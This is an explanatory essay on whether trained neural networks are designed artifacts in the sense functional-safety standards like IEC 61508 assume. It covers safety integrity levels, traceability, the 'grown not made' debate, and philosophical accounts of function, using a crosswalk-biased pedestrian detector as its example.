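# Is a trained neural network a designed artifact in the sense safety engineering assumes?

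## What safety engineering assumes about a component

Safety engineering aims to keep the risk that equipment poses to people acceptably low. It developed around components such as switches, valves, relays and, later, computer programs. The makers of such a component specify what it must do, choose a structure that will do it, and check the finished component against the specification. A neural network is also built on purpose, but an optimisation process sets the numbers that determine its behaviour, and no one chooses each number for a reason. Engineers who want to put a network in a car or an aircraft still have to argue that it is safe, and most of their methods for doing so were developed for the older kind of component.

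### Functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that bears most directly on the problem. Electropedia's entry *functional safety* (2013), part of the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". In a basic guide, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is a case of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to anything.

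A safety function is a stated action that brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. Hazard analysis, the search for ways the machine could hurt someone, shows that the blade must stop before a hand can reach it. Engineers then specify that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment determines how dependable this action has to be, based on how bad the injury would be (an amputation or a bruise) and how often someone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). Here, the required level is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2).

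A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Each grade corresponds to a band of tolerable likelihood of dangerous failure, and successive bands differ by a factor of ten.

| Level | Function needed rarely: average probability of dangerous failure when needed | Function needed often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
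|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The scale stops at 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of continuous operation. The voting draft of the standard's next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

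### From hazard to verification

IEC 61508 organizes safety work as a life cycle that runs from the first concept to the scrapping of the equipment. Engineers must decide what the safety function does, and how dependable it must be, before they design the system that performs it.

Aviation engineers follow much the same sequence under their own standards, as a simplified interlock on an aircraft's thrust reversers shows. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's airflow forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If they deploy in flight, the crew may lose control. Engineers therefore derive from the hazard analysis a requirement that the reversers stay locked unless both main landing-gear legs carry weight. They fit each leg with a switch that closes when the leg is under load, and wire the two switches in series with the valve that releases the reversers. If one switch sticks closed, the other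 still blocks the valve in the air. To verify the design, an engineer tries all four combinations of the two switches and confirms that the valve opens only when both are closed.

Every part of this interlock has a reason that someone could look up. Traceability is the documented link between a requirement, the parts that implement it and the tests that check it, and engineers expect to be able to follow that link in both directions.

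Few safety systems are as simple as the interlock. IEC's guide defines "low complexity" systems as those in which each component's failure modes are well defined and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves under a fault. Its example, a few limit switches that cut power to a motor, closely resembles the interlock. For most programmable systems, according to the guide, nobody can in practice determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour.

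Suppose the makers replace the wiring with a program. The draft of Part 3, which covers software, breaks the work into smaller steps, in this order: a specification of the software's safety requirements, an architecture, a detailed design, code, tests of each module, tests of the modules together, tests on the actual hardware, and validation of the whole (IEC, 2025). The reviewer can compare the result of each step with the step before. For example, the reviewer should be able to trace a line of code that unlocks the reversers back through a module and an architectural decision to the sentence about weight on the landing gear.

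The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). The third was still unpublished in mid-November 2026, when IEC (2026) listed Part 1 as in development, with its final vote closed on 13 November. IEC's 2026 listing for Part 3 showed the same status. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page puts publication in early 2027. The new edition will briefly address artificial intelligence. The 2025 draft of Part 1 refers to three classes of software technology. The draft applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate AI specification. It mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs it. So IEC's committee does not expect the general standard alone to cover every kind of AI software.

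### Random and systematic failure

Under IEC 61508, every failure of a safety-related system is one of two kinds, and the difference between them explains why engineers assure software the way they do.

A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a contact corroding or a spring cracking. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, Ladkin (2018) points out when quoting the 2010 definitions that "random" has a narrower sense here than in statistics and "means that your kit breaks". Nobody can tell when a particular switch will fail, but thousands of switches fail at a predictable rate. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe that rate as constant during a component's useful life and changing while the component is new or wearing out.

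Engineers can use a component's failure rate to calculate the chance that it won't work when needed. For example, a pressure switch that shuts down a pump might fail dangerously once in a million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour), and a technician might test it once a year (T = 8,760 hours). A failure goes unnoticed until the next test, which is on average half a year away. The chance that the switch has failed when it is needed is therefore about λT/2, or 0.004, which is in the SIL 2 band. A second, independent switch greatly reduces this chance, since both would have to be in a failed state at the same time.

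A systematic failure, by contrast, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", in the definition Ladkin quotes. The cause might be a wrong figure in the specification, a misplaced sign in a program or a mistake on the production line. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents removes it. Replacing the unit with an identical one does not help, and neither does running a second copy alongside it, because both copies fail on the same input. According to the notes to the definition, engineers cannot accurately quantify such failures with statistics because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

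Software does not wear out. If a program gives a wrong output while the processor and memory are sound, the fault was there when the program was installed, and the input that triggers it has only now arrived. Since the standard recognises only the two kinds of failure, every software failure counts as systematic.

This makes the table of integrity levels hard to apply to software, because a SIL is a number and no one can obtain that number for software by the method that works for switches. The IEC instead regulates how people develop the software. The 2025 draft of Part 1 acknowledges that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets developers claim to have met a safety function's target if they have met all the requirements in the standard. Those requirements are based on practical experience and judgement in industry, and they become more rigorous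 as the level rises.

This inference is much weaker than the calculation for the pressure switch. No engineer derives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour from a code review. The inference rests on a long record of programs that people wrote, reviewed and corrected, in which disciplined teams left fewer dangerous faults. That record concerns the mistakes that human programmers make, and it is far from obvious how much of it applies to a component whose contents no person wrote.

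### Three properties of an acceptable component

Aviation researchers have tried to state what all this work is supposed to establish, without tying it to any one method. The effort began at a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored in December 2015 and produced three statements called the Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum, explains them in detail. They are a research proposal with no official force, but they concisely describe what a designed component must satisfy.

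The property of intent requires the written record of what the product is to do to capture, correctly and completely, what stakeholders need, including whatever is needed to satisfy regulators and the safety assessment. The reverser interlock could fail here even with no fault in its wiring. If an aircraft lands in a crosswind and rolls for some seconds on one main leg, the interlock keeps the reversers locked just when the crew wants them, because it correctly implements a wrong requirement.

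Correctness means that the finished product does what the record calls for under all foreseeable operating conditions, which Holloway defines as the known normal and abnormal conditions outside the product and within it. If moisture freezes in both gear switches at altitude and holds them closed, the interlock lacks correctness, because cold at altitude is a known condition. Holloway warns against stretching "foreseeable" to cover everything imaginable, but thinks engineers have more often drawn the range too narrowly.

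Innocuity applies to any part of the product that nothing in the record calls for. Such a part must have no impact that would compromise the safety assessment. Holloway explains that these parts are allowed because engineers often reuse existing items and need only some of what they contain. For example, the interlock's makers might buy a controller with a maintenance mode that opens the valve for inspection on the ground. No requirement mentions this mode, but they may keep it if they can show that it cannot become active in flight.

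A product can have any of these properties and lack the others. Daw and Holloway insist in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the three properties contain nothing new, and match them to the standards for cars. Holloway helped create the properties and so is not a neutral judge of them, but the blade cover supports the claim reasonably well. The guide's hazard analysis helps establish intent, and correctness can be measured against its figures of 5 mm and one second. It is less certain that the three together are enough to justify approval, which Holloway calls an assumption that no one has yet conclusively demonstrated.

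The properties also separate what a product is like from how people made it, which IEC 61508 combines. Holloway illustrates this with a thought experiment. If a perfect oracle could answer whether a product had intent, correctness and innocuity, an approving official would not need to know anything about its development or the competence of its builders. There is no such oracle, so officials need insight into the process. A component produced by optimisation could therefore have all three properties, but it is hard to give anyone good grounds to believe that it does.

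An early trial reported by Daw and Holloway supports this. The investigators studied a neural network that monitors battery health in the backup power supply of a flight recorder. They established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data did not represent real operation well enough. One modest component is limited evidence, but the two properties they could not fully demonstrate are the ones that depend on a good statement of what the network should do.

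The Overarching Properties assume that the stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want. An applicant has to state this assumption but need not justify it. It seems safe for the thrust reversers, but often isn't safe for the tasks that lead engineers to use a neural network.

### How people train a network

In a car with a camera and an emergency brake, the safety function is to brake before the car hits a pedestrian. One component has to report whether the camera image contains a pedestrian, and where. People recognise pedestrians easily, but nobody has written a dependable rule for recognising them from the brightness of pixels, so engineers train a network to do the task.

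A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers, here the pixel values of an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve or threshold, and repeats this through many layers. The final output might be the probability p that a patch of the image shows a pedestrian. If x is the image and w is all the weights, the output is f(x; w).

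Before training starts, people make four kinds of choice:

- the architecture, meaning the number and type of layers and how they connect, which fixes the form of f but leaves w open
- the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve
- the data, in this case many road images on which people have marked the pedestrians
- the procedure, which includes how the weights start out, how large each adjustment is and when to stop

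A common objective for a detector is a penalty of −ln p on each patch that contains a pedestrian, where p is the probability the network gives to a pedestrian being there, with a matching penalty for false alarms. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The average penalty over all N examples, written L(w), measures how badly the network does with its present weights, w.

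Training then runs as a loop. The weights begin as random numbers, and the output is useless. A computer applies the network to a batch of images and works out the average penalty. Next it calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that penalty, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L(w). The computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty:

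w_new = w − η∇L(w)

where η is the step size that the engineers chose. Then it takes another batch and does the same again, often hundreds of thousands of times. When results on images kept out of the training stop improving, the engineers halt the loop and fix the weights. What they install in the car is the formula with those numbers in it.

A detector like this may have tens of millions of weights. The engineers can print every weight, but they have no document explaining why a given one is 0.031, because no one chose that value. If they repeat the training run from a different random start, they will usually get different weights and similar overall performance. They can justify the objective and the selection of images, and they can measure how often the finished network misses a pedestrian. When it misses one, such as a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge, the cause may be a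 functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in capability even though nothing has broken.

Developers train a general-purpose language model with the same kind of loop on a far larger scale. The model, which has many billions of weights, is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or automatic graders give to its output. The finished model can draft a contract, correct a program or summarise a medical record, and users keep finding new uses for it. Unlike the detector's makers, who knew they wanted it to find pedestrians, a language model's developers have only a broad idea of a helpful system and no complete list of what people will ask it to do.

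### What the classical argument needs

IEC's life cycle and the Overarching Properties between them take seven things for granted about a component:

1. It has a settled function. People agree on what the component is for, and so on what would count as its failing.
2. Its makers have a specification. The text states what the component must do, and how dependably, in enough detail for someone else to check the result against it, and it exists before the design does.
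3. Engineers can trace its structure to that specification. For each requirement they can point to the parts that realise it, and for each part they can give the reason it is there, as with the second switch in the interlock.
4. It contains no harmful extras. Where the component does more than the specification asks, engineers know what the surplus is and can show that it does not endanger anyone.
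5. Its failures fit a known model. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, and the remaining failures go back to human mistakes of the sort that careful development tends to prevent or expose.
6. Tests on it are meaningful. Engineers can try every case, as they can with two switches, or else they know enough about the structure to say which untried cases will turn out like the ones they tried.
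7. Its operating range is fixed. The conditions under which the argument holds are on record, and if the conditions or the component change, someone reopens the argument.

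## Whether a trained network is made, designed or grown

These assumptions are easiest to meet when a component's makers chose each part for a reason, as the makers of the reverser interlock did. Nobody chose the weights of a pedestrian detector that way, though engineers did set out to produce a detector and succeeded. Whether that makes it a designed artifact depends on whether "designed" requires a reason for each part or only an intention to produce the whole.

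### The philosophical definition

Philosophers usually define an artifact fairly broadly, as an object that someone has made on purpose and for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces this definition to Aristotle and cites Risto Hilpinen for its modern form. It has three conditions. Someone must have produced the object intentionally, which excludes stars and salamanders but also the shavings from a woodcarver's knife. The maker must have modified some material, which excludes a stick that someone throws for a dog. The maker must also have had some further goal, which excludes a sheet of paper that someone idly tears up before throwing it away.

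A pedestrian detector meets the condition of intentional production. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, quote Hilpinen's 1992 version of the condition, which requires that the intention that brings an object into existence include a description of its type, and that the object fit that description. "Pedestrian detector" is such a description. It does not specify the detector's internal workings, so the makers can meet the condition without knowing how the detector will work.

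A network may also have abilities that nobody intended. Trott notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that language models learn to do things nobody explicitly trained them to do, because those things help them predict the next word. Such abilities are more like by-products, such as the woodcarver's shavings, than like the carving, except that they remain part of the network. Hilpinen's definition applies to whole objects, so it cannot separate a network's intended abilities from its unintended ones.

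The requirement to modify a material fits a network less obviously, because a network consists of numbers, although training does change the weights. Some philosophers count software as an artifact anyway. For those who require a physical object, installing the weights changes the electrical state of the memory chip in the car.

The detector was clearly made for a purpose. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes AI systems in general as "all purpose-built", disputing marketing that presents chess programs, translators and chatbots as one flexible technology. Her description is harder to accept for a general-purpose language model, whose developers want it to serve purposes they have not thought of. But Houkes and Vermaas allow for artifacts to be used in ways their makers did not plan. Chemists first produced aspirin as a painkiller, and it is still an artifact when people take it in low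 doses to prevent blood clots.

So a trained network is an artifact in the standard sense, though that sense is not very clear, because each of its conditions comes in degrees. The encyclopedia entry calls this the continuum problem. People who walk the same way to a vegetable garden every day wear a path without meaning to, and it may look exactly like one made deliberately. A stone used as a hammer gradually becomes round, and nobody can say at which blow it became a modified stone. Houkes and Vermaas have the same difficulty with "production". If producing something means physically changing it to serve a practical end, then Jupiter is an artifact, since engineers alter its orbit very slightly when they use its gravity to speed up a probe.

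The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded in 2007 that "artifact" cannot be usefully defined for theoretical work. That may be too pessimistic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, a line drawn across a continuum can still be useful if people know what they need it for.

### Explaining how structure produces function

Safety engineers need to know whether anyone can explain how a component's internal workings produce what it does. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, calls such an account a technological explanation and describes two ways to give one.

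The top-down way starts from the behaviour, splits it into simpler behaviours and names the part responsible for each. In the interlock, keeping the thrust reversers locked in flight splits into sensing weight on the left leg, sensing weight on the right leg, and blocking the valve unless both signals are present. A switch on each leg does the sensing, and the series wiring does the blocking. The bottom-up way starts from the parts. Load on a leg closes the contact in its switch, current flows through a series circuit only if every contact in it is closed, and the valve needs current to open. The valve therefore opens only when both legs carry weight.

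A component is designed part by part if its makers had an explanation like this before they built it and chose the parts because of it. This standard is stronger than Hilpinen's, and De Ridder does not require it for something to be an artifact, or even to have a function. People can know what a car is for without knowing how it works, and an engineer's evidence that a device can do its job may come partly from testing prototypes.

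The stronger standard matters to safety when something goes wrong. De Ridder argues that people can find out how an artifact malfunctions only by comparing it with how it was supposed to work. If the thrust reversers stay locked after a normal landing, a mechanic can check whether each switch closes under load, as it should. When a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes, the engineers know what the whole detector should have done, but no particular weight was supposed to be larger.

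Whether a network is designed also matters for trust. A driver who doesn't know how the starter works still has good reason to expect the car to start, because competent people designed it. According to De Ridder, this competence means that designers tend to have correct beliefs about how their products work, build them skilfully, and tell the truth about what they are for. The makers of a network may be skilful and truthful but still lack correct beliefs about how it works, because they have hardly any beliefs about that at all. An assessor who takes their word for what happens inside the network is relying on knowledge the makers do not have.

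### Which layers people designed

A trained network has several layers, and people designed some of them in the stronger sense.

| Layer | What settles it | Can the makers say how it contributes to the function? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers write it | Yes, line by line |
| Architecture | Engineers choose it, often after many trials | For some features |
| Training objective | Engineers choose it | Yes for the formula, less so for its effects |
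| Data | People collect, select and label it | For groups of examples, rarely for single ones |
| Weights | An optimisation process sets them | Not from the way they arose |

The code includes the training loop and the program that applies the finished formula in the car. It is ordinary software, so ordinary assurance methods apply to it.

The architecture is a mixed case. Many image networks apply the same small filter to every part of the picture because a pedestrian on the left looks much like a pedestrian on the right. Other features have no such rationale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, give the example of SwiGLU, a type of layer found in many language models, in the book's online supplement, *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*. Its inventor found it by a kind of blind trial and error,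 and the paper that introduced it offered no explanation for why it works: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". A person did choose SwiGLU, but because it improved the score rather than because they knew what it does.

Engineers have good but coarse reasons for their choice of objective and data. They use the penalty −ln p because it is large for confident misses. They can also explain why they added ten thousand night-time images, but they usually cannot say what any one of those images contributed to the finished detector. With a language model, no one has even read most of the training text.

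The weights do not meet the stronger standard. Engineers can print each one and calculate the network's output for any image, so a network is never mysterious in the way that an unknown material might be. But in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this knowledge to a description in terms of quantum fields of a car's differential, the gearing that lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds in a bend. The physics may be complete, but a person who wants to know how the differential works needs an explanation of the gears. Similarly, an engineer can work through several million multiplications to find that the detector missed a particular pedestrian, but the calculation won't show which other pedestrians it will miss.

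Interpretability researchers can sometimes discover what a group of weights does, but for now they mostly do so after training, too late for the discovery to have influenced the weights. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes the company's plan to use interpretability tools to steer training.

### "Grown more than built"

Some of the people who build and study neural networks think "grown" describes them better than "made". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who works on interpretability, says that "we don't make them, we grow them". Olah compares the architecture to a scaffold and the training objective to a light. People design both, and the working parts of the network grow along the scaffold towards the light. He likens the result to a biological organism but also calls it an artifact, and the two descriptions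 are compatible under Hilpinen's definition.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares developing an AI system to growing a plant. An AI company picks the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis. In both cases, he argues, the detailed structure is unpredictable beforehand and hard to explain afterwards. He contrasts this with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. When a language model summarises a financial document, he says, no one can explain precisely why it uses one word rather than another.

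Yudkowsky and Soares draw the sharpest contrast with older engineering, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say its engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, because if they had not known what a gear did, "they wouldn't have put the gear in the machine". Including only parts whose function is known is very nearly the definition of designing something part by part.

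Automatic tuning alone does not separate a trained network from a designed one. The team behind Deep Thought, the chess computer that preceded Deep Blue, had a computer adjust some of its evaluation weights to fit grandmasters' moves. Each of those weights belonged to a feature that a person had named, such as king safety, so the optimiser determined only how much that feature counted. In a modern network, the optimiser also determines what the features are.

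Several generations of models later, developers still generally admit that they do not understand how their models work. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, said that one can water and weed a tomato plant without having any idea how it works. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, reported that AI companies still do not know exactly how their models think.

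Critics of this language answer that people decide everything that shapes the weights. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* objects to descriptions in which a model seems to act and learn without anyone behind it, and proposes asking first which human decisions optimised it to behave as it did. A commenter in the online discussion *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* argues that developers have a lot of control through training, much as engineers can't steer a rocket's exhaust once it has left the engine but can shape the engine so that the exhaust does what they want. For example, developers who want a model that plays chess well put a lot of chess in the data.

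This reply is right that people have control over networks, but it does less to show that networks are designed. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards causes their order without choosing it. Rocket engineers have a theory of gas flow that lets them work out what a change in the nozzle will do, while developers know in a general way that training on more chess games makes a network better at chess. As segyges observes in *Do we understand how neural networks*, no method of reading the training code will reveal what poem the finished model will write, and people find out most things about a large network by trial and error.

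The other worry is that if a model grew, perhaps nobody is at fault for what it does. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises a related concern about the word "hallucination", which covers false outputs with quite different causes, such as missing source material and manipulated training data. "Grown" could blur causes in the same way. But the word does not have to excuse anyone, because a company that releases a product it cannot predict has still decided to release it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not use the word as an excuse either. On 8 July 2025 Grok 3, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started to call itself MechaHitler. They say that this would be bad in one way if the builders had intended it, and bad in another way if the builders had been aiming for something else and could not predict the result.

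Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It conveys quickly that people can create something without fully understanding it, but it does not specify what they fail to understand. Trott prefers to say directly that engineers know what they train a language model to do and how they train it, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. This statement is more useful than the metaphor for an assurance argument because an assessor can ask about each part separately.

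### Grapes, a circuit and an antenna

People have made other useful things that they could not explain. Another commenter in the discussion about how AIs work groups trained networks with plant varieties and most medicines, and puts bridges, aircraft and the Linux operating system in a separate class. People can usually explain why a bridge behaves as it does, but often cannot explain why a drug does.

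Sperber's example of a biological artifact is the seedless grape. Sperber argues that the fruit still helps the plant reproduce, even though it has no seeds and seems to be wholly a product of culture. It still attracts animals that eat it and spread the plant, but these animals are now people, who spread it by taking cuttings. Biological and human purposes are too mixed here to be separated.

The growers knew very little about how the vines produced seedless grapes. They noticed vines with seedless fruit and propagated them for centuries, but geneticists didn't trace the main form of seedlessness to a mutation in a single gene until 2018. People had reason to trust the grapes because a great many others had eaten them.

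New varieties have no such record. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, bred partly from a wild species. It made excellent crisps but contained unusually high levels of glycoalkaloids, the natural poisons in potatoes, and its sponsors withdrew it about three years later. The breeders had selected for the qualities they measured and got high glycoalkaloid levels as well. Breeders now routinely measure glycoalkaloids in new varieties. They can do this without understanding everything else about a potato because they know which poison to look for.

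A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996 is closer to a neural network, since a computer did the selecting. Thompson used a chip whose cells an engineer can reconnect by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. This is awkward for a human designer, because the cells react within billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. The computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, scored how well the chip's output separated the tones, and produced the next 50 strings by recombining and altering the better ones. After about 5,000 rounds, it had a circuit that could distinguish the two tones.

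Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and roughly a third did. A few of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit still worked less well when they were held constant, presumably because they affected their neighbours through physical side effects that digital designers try to prevent. The same string of bits also worked less well in a different area of the same chip. Thompson's complete wiring diagram therefore did not explain the circuit's behaviour.

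A detector is more portable than this circuit because it runs as digital arithmetic. Its weights give practically the same outputs on any working processor, whatever the quirks of the particular chip. But as with the circuit, a complete record of its structure does not explain how it works.

The antennas on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, three small satellites launched on 22 March 2006, had a similar origin and a much better outcome. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden used an evolutionary algorithm to find the antenna's shape. The algorithm varied the lengths and angles of short pieces of wire, a simulator calculated the radio field each shape would produce, and the better shapes became the starting point for the next round. The result looks like a paper clip bent out of shape. The team could not have given a reason for any single bend, except that the whole shape scored well.

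The antenna team did have a theory that applied to every shape the algorithm could propose. Their simulator used the laws of electromagnetism, which determine the field of a bent wire from its geometry. They also had a short, exact specification: a minimum signal strength over a stated range of directions, an electrical match to the radio at two frequencies, and limits on size and weight. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, they changed the scoring and had new antennas in less than a month.

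NASA qualified the antenna for flight much as it would have qualified one drawn by a person. Engineers built it and measured its signal in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. They also tested flight units under launch vibration and in the vacuum and temperatures of space. None of these tests required anyone to know why the wire bends where it does. The engineers could measure the field at many angles, and physics gave them good reason to expect no surprises at the angles in between. The makers of a pedestrian detector have no specification as short as the antenna's and no comparable theory of how the output changes from one street scene to the next.

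## What function a trained network has, and when it malfunctions

Engineers can call a missed pedestrian a failure only if they have some idea of what the detector is for. Its makers named it after the function they wanted it to have, but training may have rewarded something else, and what the detector does in the car may differ from both.

Suppose a company trains a pedestrian detector on images from city centres, and 95% of the pedestrians in them are on crosswalks. The trained network relies heavily on the crosswalks' white stripes. It gives a probability of 0.99 to a person on a crosswalk and only 0.2 to the same person anywhere else. A woman then crosses the road halfway between two junctions, in good light and in full view of the camera. The network outputs 0.2 and the car doesn't brake, even though the camera, processor and memory are all working properly.

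One engineer might say that the detector malfunctioned and needs repair. Another might answer that it did what its training had shaped it to do, so the company should change the training images. Or the detector may never have had the function its makers claimed, and they should have claimed only that it finds people on crosswalks. The four main philosophical accounts of what gives a thing its function lead to different conclusions about the detector.

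### The designer's intention

On the simplest account, an artifact's function is whatever its designer meant it to do. Karen Neander defended a version of this in 1991. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Neander asks only that designers choose the object for some result and think, or at least hope, that it will produce that result. A hammer has its function as soon as someone makes it to drive nails, while wings acquired theirs over a long history of natural selection. By this test the crosswalk detector malfunctions, because its makers wanted it to find pedestrians wherever they walk and it missed one.

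The account works well for inventions, which matters because a newly trained network may be the first of its kind. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which already had the function of joining two edges of cloth. An early prototype that didn't work would have had the same function.

But hope is a low standard for giving something a function. De Ridder objects that a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks still doesn't produce a spacecraft. The same objection applies to safety claims, because on Neander's account a company could give its product a safety function merely by hoping that it will work.

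Designers' intentions can also conflict. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Uber's developers presumably wanted the car to avoid everyone, and the software malfunctioned by that standard, even though it worked according to the design they had chosen.

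The account also doesn't assign functions to the parts inside a network. The engineers meant the whole detector to find pedestrians, but nobody designed any particular group of weights to respond to stripes. On this account, those weights therefore have no function and cannot malfunction.

### A history of selection

Ruth Millikan's theory bases a thing's function on what earlier things of the same kind did. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and their doing so helps explain why animals with hearts left descendants. Millikan calls this a direct proper function. A diseased heart still has this function, so it can malfunction. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) argues that accounts of function that ignore history deal badly with things that cannot perform their functions.

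Artifacts can have histories of this sort too. People keep making can openers because earlier ones opened cans. A newly trained network has no such predecessors, but engineers often train several candidates, keep the one with the best score and copy it into every car. The copies exist because the original did well at marking the people in the company's test images. If nearly all of those people were on crosswalks, this history gives the copies a function that hardly extends to marking people elsewhere.

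Millikan's second notion, the derived proper function, can apply to the original network. A thing gets a derived proper function from the function of whatever produced it. Her example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever had. The shade has no history of its own, but it is for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it is for matching the animal's skin to its surroundings. In a later essay, Millikan makes a similar point about copying machines. A copying machine is for reproducing whatever page someone gives it, so when the page is new, the machine may have a precise function that no copying machine has had before.

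A trained network can get a derived function from either of two producers, its makers' intention or the training procedure. On Millikan's view, an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended, so a detector that gets its function this way is for finding pedestrians everywhere, even if it works in a completely new way or doesn't work at all. Developers have reused this kind of training procedure for decades, largely because it reliably finds weights with a low penalty. The weights it produces are then for keeping the penalty low on images like the ones in training, and a network can do this while missing most people away from crosswalks. A detector that misses those people malfunctions if its function comes from the intention, but probably not if it comes from the training procedure.

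### What training selects for

Training may not be selection at all. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. The training loop for a detector usually adjusts a single set of weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) nevertheless call training a form of artificial selection, and they take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in lowering the penalty. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves the weights toward a lower penalty, but they think this doesn't matter because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it. The absence of a population seems at least as important a difference.

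Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens the successful ones, is closer to the biological case. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe a simple version. A model picks a response at random, with a probability proportional to that response's weight, and each success increases the weight. If response i has a share pᵢ of the total weight and earns a payoff uᵢ, and the average payoff is ū, then its share changes on average in proportion to

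pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Biologists use the same expression, with fitness in place of payoff, to describe how one type's share of a population changes. Responses that do better than average become more common, just as fitter types do.

On Millikan's theory, a network's weights could get a function from training even if training is only loosely like evolution. A chameleon's new shade has a derived function, even though the chameleon does not try out several colours and keep the best. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the theory also covers the products of selection within a single lifetime.

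It is harder to say what training selected the weights for. Compare the crosswalk detector with a rival that gives a probability of 0.9 to every pedestrian, on a crosswalk or off it, and suppose both do equally well on patches with nobody in them. With the penalty −ln p, the averages over the pedestrians in the training images are:

- crosswalk detector: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1.61 ≈ 0.09
- rival: −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

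The crosswalk detector has the lower penalty, so training favours it. On roads where half the pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, its average penalty would rise to about 0.81, while the other detector's would stay at 0.105. In the training images, sensitivity to stripes coincided so closely with success at finding pedestrians that a network could get a lower penalty by relying on the stripes.

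Philosophers have a similar dispute about toads. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Neander thinks the state represents such objects, so a toad that snaps at a scrap of black card has perceived it correctly. Philosophers who think the state represents what fed the toads say that the toad has made a mistake.

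The detector's case is clearer in one way, because the company's goal influenced the weights only through the images, the labels and the objective. These barely penalised a network for missing people away from crosswalks, so the training record gives little support to the claim that the weights were selected for finding pedestrians everywhere. Anyone who says this is the detector's function has to appeal to what its makers intended.

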